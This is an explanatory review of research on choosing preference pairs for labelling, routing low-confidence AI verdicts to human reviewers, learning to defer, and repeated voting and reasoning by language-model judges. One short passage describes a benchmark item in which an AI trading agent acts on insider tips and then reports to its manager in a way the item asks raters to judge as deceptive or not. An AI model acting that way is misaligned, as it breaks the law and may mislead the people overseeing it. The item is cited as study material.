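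These results don't directly contradict those of Yang and colleagues, whose answers all came from one model. There, a large gap marked a distinction that the model was already making, whereas Melikidze and colleagues used answers from models of very different ability, and a large gap was a predicted difference in quality. Melikidze and colleagues also didn't test uncertainty sampling in its usual form. Their "most uncertain comparison" is the one with the widest range of plausible win probabilities, and that range needn't be centred on one half.

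### Difficult pairs with known labels

Two other groups studied pairs that already had labels, and drew opposite conclusions about the difficult ones. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and measured its loss on each pair in the other. They repeated this until every pair had three measurements, and counted pairs with a high loss as difficult. The difficulty ranking was much the same across models.

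They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, more carefully curated dataset. Models trained only on the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of the curated dataset, beat models trained on everything. On UltraFeedback, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% on average. Larger models could use more of the data. On the curated dataset, performance peaked at 64% of the data for a model with 3 billion parameters and at 81% for one with 14 billion.

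Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained only on the most difficult 10% of pairs, those with the smallest implicit reward gaps. They computed the gaps with a separate model that had already been through preference training. They tested this on four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs, training a reward model with 2 billion parameters and a chatbot with 8 billion. On all four, both the reward model and the chatbot did better than with a random 10%. In most cases the chatbot also did slightly better than with the full dataset, but the reward model's overall score was higher with the full dataset on three of the four.

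The pairs Qi and colleagues select probably include few near ties. They subtract the rejected answer's implicit reward from the preferred answer's and select the pairs with the lowest signed differences, which are those where the model gives the rejected answer a much higher reward. Gao and colleagues' loss is also highest for these pairs, but their rule discards them. If a model ranked 30 of 100 pairs opposite to their labels, Qi and colleagues' rule would keep the 10 with the largest reversed gaps. Gao and colleagues' rule, set to discard half of the data, would remove all 30, along with the 20 closest pairs that the model ranked in line with their labels. The two groups therefore differ mainly on whether to train on pairs where the model's ranking strongly contradicts the label, and neither isolated the effect of near ties.

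Qi and colleagues compared their rule with Gao and colleagues' method, which produced a worse chatbot on UltraFeedback than random selection did. But Qi and colleagues limited every method to 10% of the data, whereas Gao and colleagues had kept 50% of UltraFeedback. The easiest tenth of a dataset may well teach a model nothing new, even if the easiest half makes good training data.

Both rules need the label first, so a developer can't use them to choose which pairs to send to people, but could use them to decide which labels to recheck or leave out of training.

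### When the answers are unreliable

A pair can be informative in theory and still produce a poor label. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build this into a model of how people answer. Their model places items on a map where similar items are close together, and a person prefers whichever item is nearer to their ideal point. The person perceives the squared distance to each item with an error that grows in proportion to it. With the noise constant set to 1, the formula gives:

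| Distance of the two items from the ideal | Chance of picking the nearer item |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1.01 | 50.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 67% |
| 10 and 11 | 53% |

In the first row, the items can be near-copies. In the last, they can lie far apart on opposite sides of the ideal, so that neither resembles what the person wants. The method therefore selects pairs a moderate distance apart. The model assumes that people answer unreliably at both extremes, but the researchers didn't measure this in people. The method found useful questions quickly in tests on artificial data, on the recorded choices of one person comparing summaries of Reddit posts, and on a simulated robot.

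For near ties, unreliable answers matter only if they are noisier than the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The Fisher calculation already allows for people choosing the lower-scoring output almost half the time when the gap is small, but not for people who stop comparing and guess. If a share g of the answers to a tied pair are guesses, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.25(1 − g)². When half the answers are guesses, it is about 0.06, less than the 0.09 from a comparison in which one output has a 90% chance of being chosen and nobody guesses. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't show how common guessing is, because ordinary noise would also make people change their choices.

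### Which explanations researchers have tested

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Gap estimated by | Chosen before labelling? | Source of labels | Pairs favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Language model in training | Yes | Reward model | Small gaps |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model in training | Yes | Reward models | Varied pairs, moderate gaps |
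| Zhao and Jun | Reward model in training | Yes | People | Unsettled near ties |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Group of reward models | Yes | Language-model judge | Large gaps |
| Gao and colleagues | Models trained on the other half | No | Existing datasets | Pairs where model and label agree |
| Qi and colleagues | Separate trained model | No | People and AI systems | Pairs where model and label disagree |

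The best-tested explanation is that the effect depends on what is being trained. Melikidze and colleagues held the prompts, answers and judge constant and found that the selection rule that produced the best chatbot also produced the worst reward model. Choosing uncertain comparisons instead of random pairs cut the chatbot's gain to about a third but left the reward model about as good. The purpose of the training can't explain everything, though, because the largest-plausible-gap rule produced the best reward model and one of the best chatbots.

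Which model estimates the gap seems to matter less than what the gap measures. Qi and colleagues repeated one experiment with three selector models, and the resulting reward models scored between 0.749 and 0.759, compared with 0.719 for random selection. No experiment in the table compared the language model's implicit gap with a direct estimate of the quality gap on the same pairs. That comparison would show whether Yang and colleagues' small-gap pairs were useful because they were close or because the model hadn't yet learned the difference.

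Gao and colleagues tested whether label noise was the cause by reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that wrong labels weren't the main cause. The test rules out the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, but it is much weaker evidence against the labels being close to random, because reversing random labels leaves about as many errors. Difficult pairs also did more harm in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than in the curated dataset, so wrong labels may still account for part of the effect.

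Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs exceed what a small model can learn, and their results for different model sizes support this. But size doesn't explain why Yang and colleagues reached a different conclusion, since both groups used models of around 8 billion parameters.

The value of labeling near ties could depend heavily on whether people or AI systems supply the labels. A reward model that always picks the output with the higher score gives a consistent answer even when the gap is tiny, while a person may hesitate or guess. Experiments with simulated annotators could therefore make close pairs look more useful than they would be with people. Qi and colleagues' results show no clear sign of this. Their rule beat random selection by 1.7 and 2.5 percentage points on two datasets with human labels, and by 1.3 to 4.0 points on three with labels from AI systems. But those datasets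 differ in many other ways, and the selected pairs were mostly confident disagreements.

None of these experiments had people label a new set of pairs chosen by each rule. Recorded labels come from annotators who saw easy and hard pairs mixed together, so we can't tell from them whether people would become more or less careful if nearly every pair were close.

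## Does sending low-confidence cases to people raise accuracy?

When the aim is a correct verdict on each output, rather than a better-trained model, human review helps only if the person is more likely to be right than the machine. Low-confidence cases are natural candidates for review because machines usually make more mistakes on them, but people may find the same cases hard, and then review gains nothing. Three recent studies collected verdicts from people and AI on the same items and reached different results.

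### How confidence-based routing works

A developer can use the AI judge's confidence in each verdict, either stated or estimated from repeated answers, to decide which cases go to people. The developer collects verdicts from both people and the AI on a set of cases with known answers, separate from the test cases, and picks the confidence threshold that gives the highest combined accuracy. On new cases, the AI's verdict stands if its confidence is above the threshold, and people decide the rest, usually by majority vote. A threshold tuned on the test cases would partly fit chance features of those cases and make the method look more accurate than it is.

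Compared with using the AI alone, routing changes accuracy by

share of cases sent to people × (human accuracy on those cases − AI accuracy on those cases)

Sending low-confidence cases to people raises overall accuracy only if people are more accurate than the AI on those cases. If people receive a tenth of the cases and get 70% of them right where the AI would have got 60%, overall accuracy rises by one percentage point. Their accuracy on the other cases doesn't affect this result, so they can help even if they are much less accurate than the AI on average.

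### A gain in fact-checking

Jain and colleagues found such a gain with 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Their AI rater, a version of Gemini trained for fact-checking, searched the web and judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate. They recruited 475 people online to do their own research and rate the sentences, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 human ratings. Specially trained raters supplied the correct labels.

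| Sentences | Number | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| AI confidence of 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but 10.8 points more accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. This added a net total of about 30 correct verdicts and took roughly 1,500 ratings, or about 50 for each additional correct verdict.

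The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 89.3% is probably a little high. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### Helping people with the cases they receive

The AI had already searched for evidence on the 280 low-confidence sentences, so Jain and colleagues tested whether showing its work to raters would help. One group of raters had no assistance, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output. Individual raters without assistance got 67.3% of the sentences right. Only one assisted group did significantly better, with 73.3% right. That group saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict.

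Withholding the verdict worked because it kept people from copying the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right, the search results and quotations raised human accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly but significantly lowered it on sentences the AI had misjudged. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

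With more ratings per sentence, the majority verdict of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which brought combined accuracy to 91.3%. But the researchers had opened this experiment to people who had taken part before, and practice improved accuracy. In a later wave, unassisted individuals got 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences right, close to the 75.1% that individuals got with evidence in the earlier experiment. Showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

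Routing still raised accuracy with the practised raters. At the same threshold of 0.62, combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. Some of the earlier rise to 91.3% therefore probably came from practice, and a developer who tested the assistance only on beginners would have overestimated its lasting value.

### Tests on a wider range of tasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested confidence-based routing on reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, factual questions and deception detection. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with people recruited online, and set the routing thresholds on separate items. On the 952 test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points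 that the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

The main obstacle was that people were less accurate than the AI even where its confidence was low. On 122 test items with some of the lowest confidence in each dataset, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people 28.4%. Giving people all 122 would have lost about 11 correct answers. The fitted rules left 93% to 99% of all test items to the AI, which avoided this loss but also limited how much people could improve accuracy.

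Shi and colleagues concentrated on safety. Their 3,957 items came from eight datasets, with tasks such as spotting deceptive messages and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. In all, 416 people took part, and the majority verdict of three unassisted raters was right on 62.5% of items, against 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet. The two made many different mistakes:

| | People right | People wrong |
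|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

A perfect router, which always picked a correct verdict when either the evaluator or people had one, would have been right on 78.0% of items. A real router gains accuracy when it sends people items from the 12.7% that only they judged correctly, and loses accuracy when it sends them items from the 15.5% that only the evaluator judged correctly.

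The researchers tried 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a measure of confidence, a way of rescaling it and a pairing of an AI model with assisted or unassisted people. For each one, they took the routing rule that did best on the test items and compared its accuracy with that of the model or the people, whichever was more accurate on that dataset. On average, routing scored 0.3 points lower, even though picking the best rule after the fact favours routing.

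Results pooled over all test items look slightly better. A rule that used whichever source had the higher confidence raised accuracy from 67.0% to 67.9% with Sonnet and from 64.9% to 65.7% with Google's Gemini. But these gains are relative to the AI alone. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs around the world, routing raised Gemini's accuracy from 67.0% to 70.0%, while people answering every question scored 71.0%. A developer with enough reviewers for that dataset would have done better without the AI, though this would have taken much more human time.

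One of the eight datasets consists of pairs of chatbot replies, where the correct answer is the reply preferred by the person who had the original conversation. When the two replies were nearly identical and people and Sonnet disagreed, people matched that preference in 42 cases and Sonnet in 25. When they disagreed on the other pairs, Sonnet matched it in 75 cases and people in 28. People also did better than Gemini on near-identical replies, by 38 to 25. This is some support for giving people outputs that are hard to tell apart, although the raters hadn't seen the earlier conversation. The three routing rules didn't use this pattern, and with unassisted people they all left accuracy slightly below Sonnet's own 53.4%. A router could use the similarity of the replies instead of the AI's confidence, but Shi and colleagues did not test one.

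### Why recalibration did not help

In the models that Shi and colleagues tested, stated confidence partly predicted which verdicts were wrong, with AUROCs of around 0.7. But a router that uses this confidence to choose cases for people will still leave many wrong verdicts uncorrected and replace many correct ones with human mistakes. On the three deception datasets that Xu and colleagues used, the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, so it was no better than chance for choosing cases to review.

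Rescaling the scores doesn't fix this if the cases stay in the same order. Rescaling can matter when a router compares human confidence with AI confidence, because the two scores then need a common scale. But a correction fitted to many tasks together can be wrong for every one of them. For example, an AI might report 80% confidence on every case in two equally large tasks but be right 90% of the time on one and 50% on the other. Lowering its confidence to 70% would match its average accuracy, but would be 20 points too low for the easier task and 20 points too high for the harder one.

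Similarly, in the experiments, with training items from different datasets pooled, rescaling reduced the overall calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

The fitted rules also rarely deferred to people. For Gemini, the threshold rule sent only 54 of 3,163 test items to people, which yielded 15 of the 418 corrections they could have made. Another rule, which used both confidence scores to predict which source was right, always selected Gemini's answer and so yielded no corrections.

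### When assistance makes people repeat the AI's mistakes

Routing depends on people and AI making different mistakes, and AI assistance can remove that difference. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

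Overall accuracy barely changed. It was 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But those averages concealed a large shift in which items people got right:

| Type of assistance | Human accuracy where that AI was wrong | Change where that AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's possible answers | Fell from 36.7% to 20.6% | Rose by 7.3 points |
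| Gemini's smaller questions | Fell from 36.2% to 21.8% | Rose by 11.5 points |

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the share on which people could correct it fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Even a perfect router would then reach about 72% accuracy, compared with 78% for people working alone.

In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then described the tips in a report to its manager. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive, and three unassisted raters all agreed. Three other raters, who saw Sonnet's arguments on both sides, all called it deceptive, but reported less confidence than the unassisted raters. Sonnet also wrongly called it deceptive, with confidence low enough for the fitted threshold to send the item to people. Sending it to people would therefore have corrected Sonnet's mistake only if the raters were unassisted.

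The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted ratings in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the change. But Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers on low-confidence items. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

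### What differs between the studies

People's average accuracy can't explain why routing worked better in some experiments than in others. Routing clearly worked in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, even though people's majority verdicts were about 7 points less accurate than the AI. In the safety experiments, people were only 3 points behind, but routing mostly failed.

The tasks are a more likely explanation. A person with a search engine can often settle a factual claim even if an AI's searches have produced mixed results, but is much less likely to settle a graduate physics question or a difficult logic puzzle. Results within the safety experiments support this. On low-confidence items, where no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, people won the disagreements on CulturalBench by 33 to 17 but lost them on a set of reasoning tasks by 17 to 11.

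Routing also raised accuracy on the safety suite's own factual questions when the AI was Sonnet. Sonnet alone got 81.2% right and unassisted people got 80.4%, while the three routing rules got between 85.0% and 86.2%. With Gemini, which already got 89.2% right, there was almost nothing to gain.

The confidence scores differed too. Jain and colleagues sampled their AI 50 times on one type of task, and the resulting scores were fairly well calibrated on that task. Shi and colleagues either took five samples, which allows only a few levels of agreement, or used the AI's stated confidence. They then fitted thresholds to several types of task at once. Pooling tasks doesn't fully explain the small gains, though, because Xu and colleagues fitted separate thresholds for most of their datasets and still gained very little.

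The safety researchers looked for datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. This left more errors for people to correct, but it also favoured material on which an AI can be confidently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the human majority would have corrected. A router that relied on agreement among Sonnet's answers never sent those cases to people.

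### Routing by predicted human advantage

A router doesn't have to treat uncertainty as a stand-in for human advantage. It can try to predict that advantage directly. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, called this approach algorithmic triage. They gave each case a score:

triage score = expected human error − expected algorithm error

Cases with the highest scores go to the algorithm, and those with the lowest go to people. This ranking compares reviewer and machine in the same way as the formula for the value of a review, but without the stakes or the cost of reviewing.

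One test of the idea involved photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. The error rate was about 5.5% when doctors handled every photograph, about 4% when an algorithm did, and about 3.5% when the photographs were divided between them. Some of the improvement came from using the doctors' freed time on the remaining photographs. If there is enough labour for one doctor per photograph and the algorithm takes three-quarters of them, each remaining photograph can have four doctors. AI developers usually have far fewer reviews than outputs, so automation won't free as much labour for their difficult cases.

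Ranking photographs by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation. Predicting human and algorithm error separately did even better, but this required photographs that several doctors had already graded.

In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to account for the human decision-maker. The usual system has a classifier that answers the question and a rejector that decides whether to use that answer or ask a person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag showed how to train both together from examples of an expert's decisions.

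Their method adds "hand over" to the list of possible answers, and the model divides a total probability of 1 among all the options. For each training case, the model incurs a loss of

−log(probability of the correct answer) − log(probability of "hand over"), counting the second term only if the expert was right

Suppose that in a certain type of case A is correct 60% of the time and B 40%, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The probabilities that minimise the average loss are in the ratio 60 : 40 : 80. If the expert is right only half the time, the ratio is 60 : 40 : 50:

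| Expert accuracy | A | B | Hand over | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | Ask the expert |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | Answer A |

The machine's best answer has a 60% chance of being right in both rows, so a confidence threshold would treat them alike. This method hands a case to the expert only when the expert is more likely than the machine to be right. Mozannar and Sontag call it consistent because, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the loss leads to the best possible rule.

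An expert can beat even a perfectly trained classifier by using information the classifier lacks, as *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) points out. A doctor may have spoken to the patient, for example. But people differ, and a developer rarely has every reviewer's verdict on every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains one model to predict whether each member of a team will be right, using only one person's verdict per case, and accounts for limits on their workloads.

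Most of this theory treats a person's accuracy as fixed, but the fact-checking raters improved with practice and changed their answers when they saw the AI's reasoning. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the theory to experts who receive additional advice. Its rules would still need new data whenever practice changes how people use that advice.

### Recent tests of learned routing

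Shi and colleagues trained a router to predict when people would outperform Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model. The router used the model's internal state after it had read a question but before it answered. It was trained on 794 questions that had both human and AI verdicts. On two of the eight datasets, dividing questions between people and Qwen with the router scored higher than using either alone.

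The router also sent 95.8% of test questions to people. Compared with asking people every time, the few times it chose Qwen gained 36 correct answers and lost 23, a net gain of 13 in more than 3,000 questions. Qwen was much less accurate than people on several datasets, so sending most questions to people was often right, but a router like this saves hardly any human effort.

Predicting when people will be right seems to be harder than predicting when the AI will be. On items from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, a model trained to predict whether Qwen's answers were correct had an average AUROC of 0.73, while a similar model trained to predict human correctness reached 0.61. A developer can get some evidence of an AI's reliability from its repeated answers and internal state, but before a person has seen a case, the developer has only that person's record on other cases.

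The researchers also gave GPT-5.4-mini a written summary of the kinds of question on which people had beaten AI in the earlier study, such as simple web searches and recognising everyday fraud, and asked it to use the summary to route new questions. This routing scored an average of 1.1 points below the AI alone across the eight datasets, a difference that could be chance. It did better than the AI alone at detecting lies and worse on cultural questions, so patterns from one set of tasks may be a poor guide to another.

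### Dividing preference labels between people and AI

Developers can use similar methods to decide which training comparisons people should label. Unlike in fact-checking, researchers usually treat a person's recorded preference as the correct answer, so people are by definition more accurate than the AI on any group of pairs. Such an experiment can show that a model trained on fewer human labels works as well, but not that people judge close pairs reliably. In the repeated comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often reversed their own choices within three days.

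Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, requested a preference label only when the model being trained was uncertain which of two answers would be preferred, and used the model's own prediction as the label for the other pairs. With about half as many requested labels, their chatbot scored 0.35 points higher on a set of standard benchmarks than one trained with direct preference optimisation on all the labels. However, when the model is confidently wrong, training on its own predictions reinforces the mistake.

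Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (*RLTHF*, 2025) looked for signs that a language model had chosen the wrong answer. The language model first labelled every pair of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores agreed with the original label. A pair can rank low because the two answers have similar scores, or because the answer the language model rejected has a clearly higher score.

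The method treats the strongest contradictions as labelling mistakes and reverses those labels automatically. It sets the cutoff using the score gap at which strong agreement begins. If that gap is 2 in favour of the label, the method reverses labels with a gap of more than 2 against them. People start with the pairs just below this cutoff and work towards weaker disagreement. The researchers then retrain the reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that seem reliable, and repeat the process.

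On two preference datasets, this scheme matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Chatbots trained on the resulting data outperformed those trained on the fully human-labelled data. People in the scheme see many of the pairs that the reward model scores closely, but they start with pairs on which two machine judgments conflict.

Human labels can also improve the machine's verdicts on pairs that people never see. For each new pair, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows several language models similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the models then vote on the new one. Labelling one difficult pair can therefore affect the verdicts on many others, so its value depends partly on how many similar pairs remain.

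## Do more time and more votes settle a hard comparison?

A developer who can't settle a near tie can ask the same judge again, ask more judges of the same kind, or give the judge more time. These options are usually cheaper than finding a better judge, especially when the judge is a language model. They settle some near ties, but on others they only make a wrong answer look well supported.

### What repeated votes can do

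Suppose each vote has probability q of going to the better output, and the votes are independent. The share of votes for the better output then varies around q, and the variation shrinks as votes accumulate. For the majority to be right 95% of the time,

votes needed ≈ 2.7 × q(1 − q)/(q − 0.5)²

Judges who are right 60% of the time need about 65 votes, and judges who are right 55% of the time need about 270. As with the (σ/Δ)² cost of measuring a quality gap, halving the lead over chance roughly quadruples the work. The table gives the accuracy of the majority:

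| Chance that one vote is right | 1 vote | 11 votes | 65 votes | 269 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 55% | 55% | 63% | 79% | 95% |
| 45% | 45% | 37% | 21% | 5% |

In the last row, the judges lean slightly towards the worse output, perhaps because it is longer, so the majority after 269 votes is wrong 95% of the time. The typical split is about 148 to 121 in both the second and third rows, so the votes alone can't show which row a pair belongs to.

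A developer can't tell from a judge's average accuracy whether more votes will help. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on half of the near ties and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 55%. With enough votes, the majority would be right on nearly all of the first half and wrong on nearly all of the second, so accuracy would fall to about 50%. The developer has to measure the majority's accuracy with different numbers of votes on pairs with known answers.

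More votes sometimes help. Shi and colleagues found this by accident when their early data on factual questions had about seven unassisted ratings per question but only about three assisted ones. The larger panels voted more accurately, so assistance looked harmful until the researchers removed the extra ratings.

### Bias and variance in rankings

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much repeated judging helps language models pick out their own correct solutions. For a pair with one correct and one incorrect solution, let p be the probability that the model scores the incorrect one at least as high. This misranking probability splits into two parts:

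p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The variance is largest when p is one half and zero when the model always ranks the pair the same way, even if wrongly. The squared bias is zero only when the model always ranks the pair correctly.

Suppose a judge misranks one pair 45% of the time and another 55% of the time. The average error is 0.5, split almost equally between squared bias and variance. If we take the majority of 269 votes from the judge on each pair, the error falls to 5% on the first and rises to 95% on the second. The judge is now far more consistent but no more accurate on average, because the error is still 0.5, with squared bias contributing about 0.45 and variance only 0.05.

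Squared bias in this sense includes some error that averaging can remove. On the first pair it falls from about 0.20 to 0.0025, because the judge leans toward the correct choice and extra votes make a correct verdict more likely. It stays high only on pairs where the judge leans toward the wrong choice. Across a large set of pairs, squared bias should therefore fall at first and then level off as votes are added.

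Buvanesh and colleagues found this pattern with two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition mathematics, programming problems and puzzles. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and then scored them in repeated rounds. The researchers compared three procedures: scoring each solution alone, scoring pairs of solutions that had similar scores so far, and scoring random groups of four together. They ran each procedure 20 times to estimate how often it misranked each pair of solutions.

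With random groups of four, doubling the rounds from 10 to 20 cut the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the error. The researchers fitted a curve to the falling variance, assumed that squared bias would stay constant, and extrapolated that it would make up 91% to 99% of the error after unlimited rounds.

This left many correct solutions unused. A perfect selector would succeed whenever at least one of the 128 solutions was correct, and the models' own selections levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below that. The accuracy of a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also levelled off about 9 points below the maximum when it chose among eight attempts at command-line tasks.

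In these experiments the models judged their own work, so they may have shared the misunderstanding that produced a wrong solution. After 20 rounds, the error when Qwen judged its own solutions was 0.17 in mathematics and 0.23 in programming. When GPT-OSS-20B judged them instead, it was 0.07 and 0.13. A different judge can also make different mistakes without being better overall. Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, had about as much squared bias as Qwen on the programming problems, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Gemma was right on 7.7% of all pairs and Qwen on the other 6.2%.

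Combining different models may therefore help more than asking one model again, but the gain can be small on close pairs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easier set and from a single model in the harder set. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted how often its two verdicts conflicted. Even the most consistent of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of the easier pairs and 25% of the harder ones. Panels of three models reduced inconsistency by 7% to 13% relative to their best member on the easier set, but by only 2% to 4% on the harder one. These figures measure consistency, so a panel whose members share a bias could score well and still be wrong.

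### Comparing similar outputs with each other

Buvanesh and colleagues tested a method that concentrates effort on close comparisons by pairing solutions with similar scores. Its rankings had higher variance than those from random groups, including random pairs, probably because similar solutions are harder to tell apart. On the programming problems, though, similar pairing had lower squared bias, so some of its comparisons may have revealed differences that random ones did not. Random groups of four still had similar or lower total error at the tested budgets.

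Exam boards have met a related problem with adaptive comparative judgment. In this method, examiners don't give each essay a mark. They repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and software turns their choices into scores, usually with a model like Bradley–Terry. The adaptive version pairs essays whose estimated scores are close. The usual measure of how trustworthy the scores are is

reliability = 1 − (average squared error of the scores)/(variance of the estimated scores)

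Adaptive pairing can raise the reported reliability without making the ranking more accurate. Suppose a few average essays win their first comparisons by luck. The software then matches them mainly with other early winners, so few later comparisons can correct the gap between them and the early losers. The estimated scores spread out more than the essays' true quality does. If this raises the variance of the estimated scores from 1 to 2 while the estimated squared error stays at 0.5, the reported reliability rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

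Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, used simulations in 2015 to show that adaptive pairing can inflate reliability in this way. A developer who spends most comparisons on near ties could therefore mistake a high reliability figure for evidence of accuracy. It is safer to check the ranking against a second set of comparisons between randomly chosen outputs.

### Asking the judge a different question

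Changing what the judge sees can correct an error that repetition would preserve. One mathematics problem that Buvanesh and colleagues used asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, under conditions that allow two products, 576 and 1/576. Of the model's 128 solutions, 67 gave 576 and only 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, so a majority vote would have been wrong. One incorrect solution assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1. The model gave that solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when scoring it alone, but 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 when scoring it alongside three others. In one such group, the correct answer led the model to find that the numbers could be less than 1.

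Some ties occur only because the judge's scores are too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave both responses the same score in about 67% of pairs, whereas the reference scores tied in only 16%.

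Landesberg then showed GPT-5 both responses together for 7,000 pairs and asked which was better. In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5's separate scores had tied although the reference scores differed. The direct comparison was right on 78.5% of these ties, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy was 66.3% where the reference scores were close and 94.1% where they were far apart. A developer who sent every tied pair to people would therefore have used human time on many pairs that GPT-5 could already judge fairly well.

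The result doesn't show that direct comparison is a general solution, because the improvement was less consistent when GPT-5 had to choose among four responses with a limited number of calls. It was also smallest for pairs of responses closest in quality, which are the most likely to remain near ties after a direct comparison.

Asking a judge to reason before it answers can also help more than asking it to vote. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen 3 models on pairs of chatbot answers chosen to be difficult. The combined verdicts used three times as much computation as a single verdict, while reasoning first used only 1.6 to 1.9 times as much:

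| Model size | Single verdict | Combined verdicts | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 44.5% | 46.1% | 46.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.6% | 45.6% | 60.1% |
| 4 billion | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% |

Combining verdicts barely changed accuracy, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of the middle model, which was already right less than half the time. Reasoning helped the two larger models a lot but hardly helped the smallest, probably because the smallest couldn't work out the answers, however many words it used.

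How much reasoning helps also depends on what the judge is missing. On safety questions, the largest model was right 84.2% of the time without help, 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with a written scoring guide. Safety verdicts depend on a policy about what a chatbot should refuse, which reasoning alone can't supply. Feng and colleagues similarly had the judge write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, which reduced inconsistency on their harder pairs by 16%. Increasing a different model's reasoning effort helped only slightly.

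### Do people judge better when they take longer?

People spend longer on close comparisons. In the study by Feng and colleagues, graduate-level annotators took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare two answers in the easier set and 10.4 minutes in the harder set. The share of pairs with conflicting verdicts still rose, from 14.5% in the easier set to 33.2% in the harder one. The two verdicts on each pair came from different people, so the increase may reflect differences in taste as well as mistakes. The annotators also chose how long to spend, and might have disagreed even more if they had stopped sooner.

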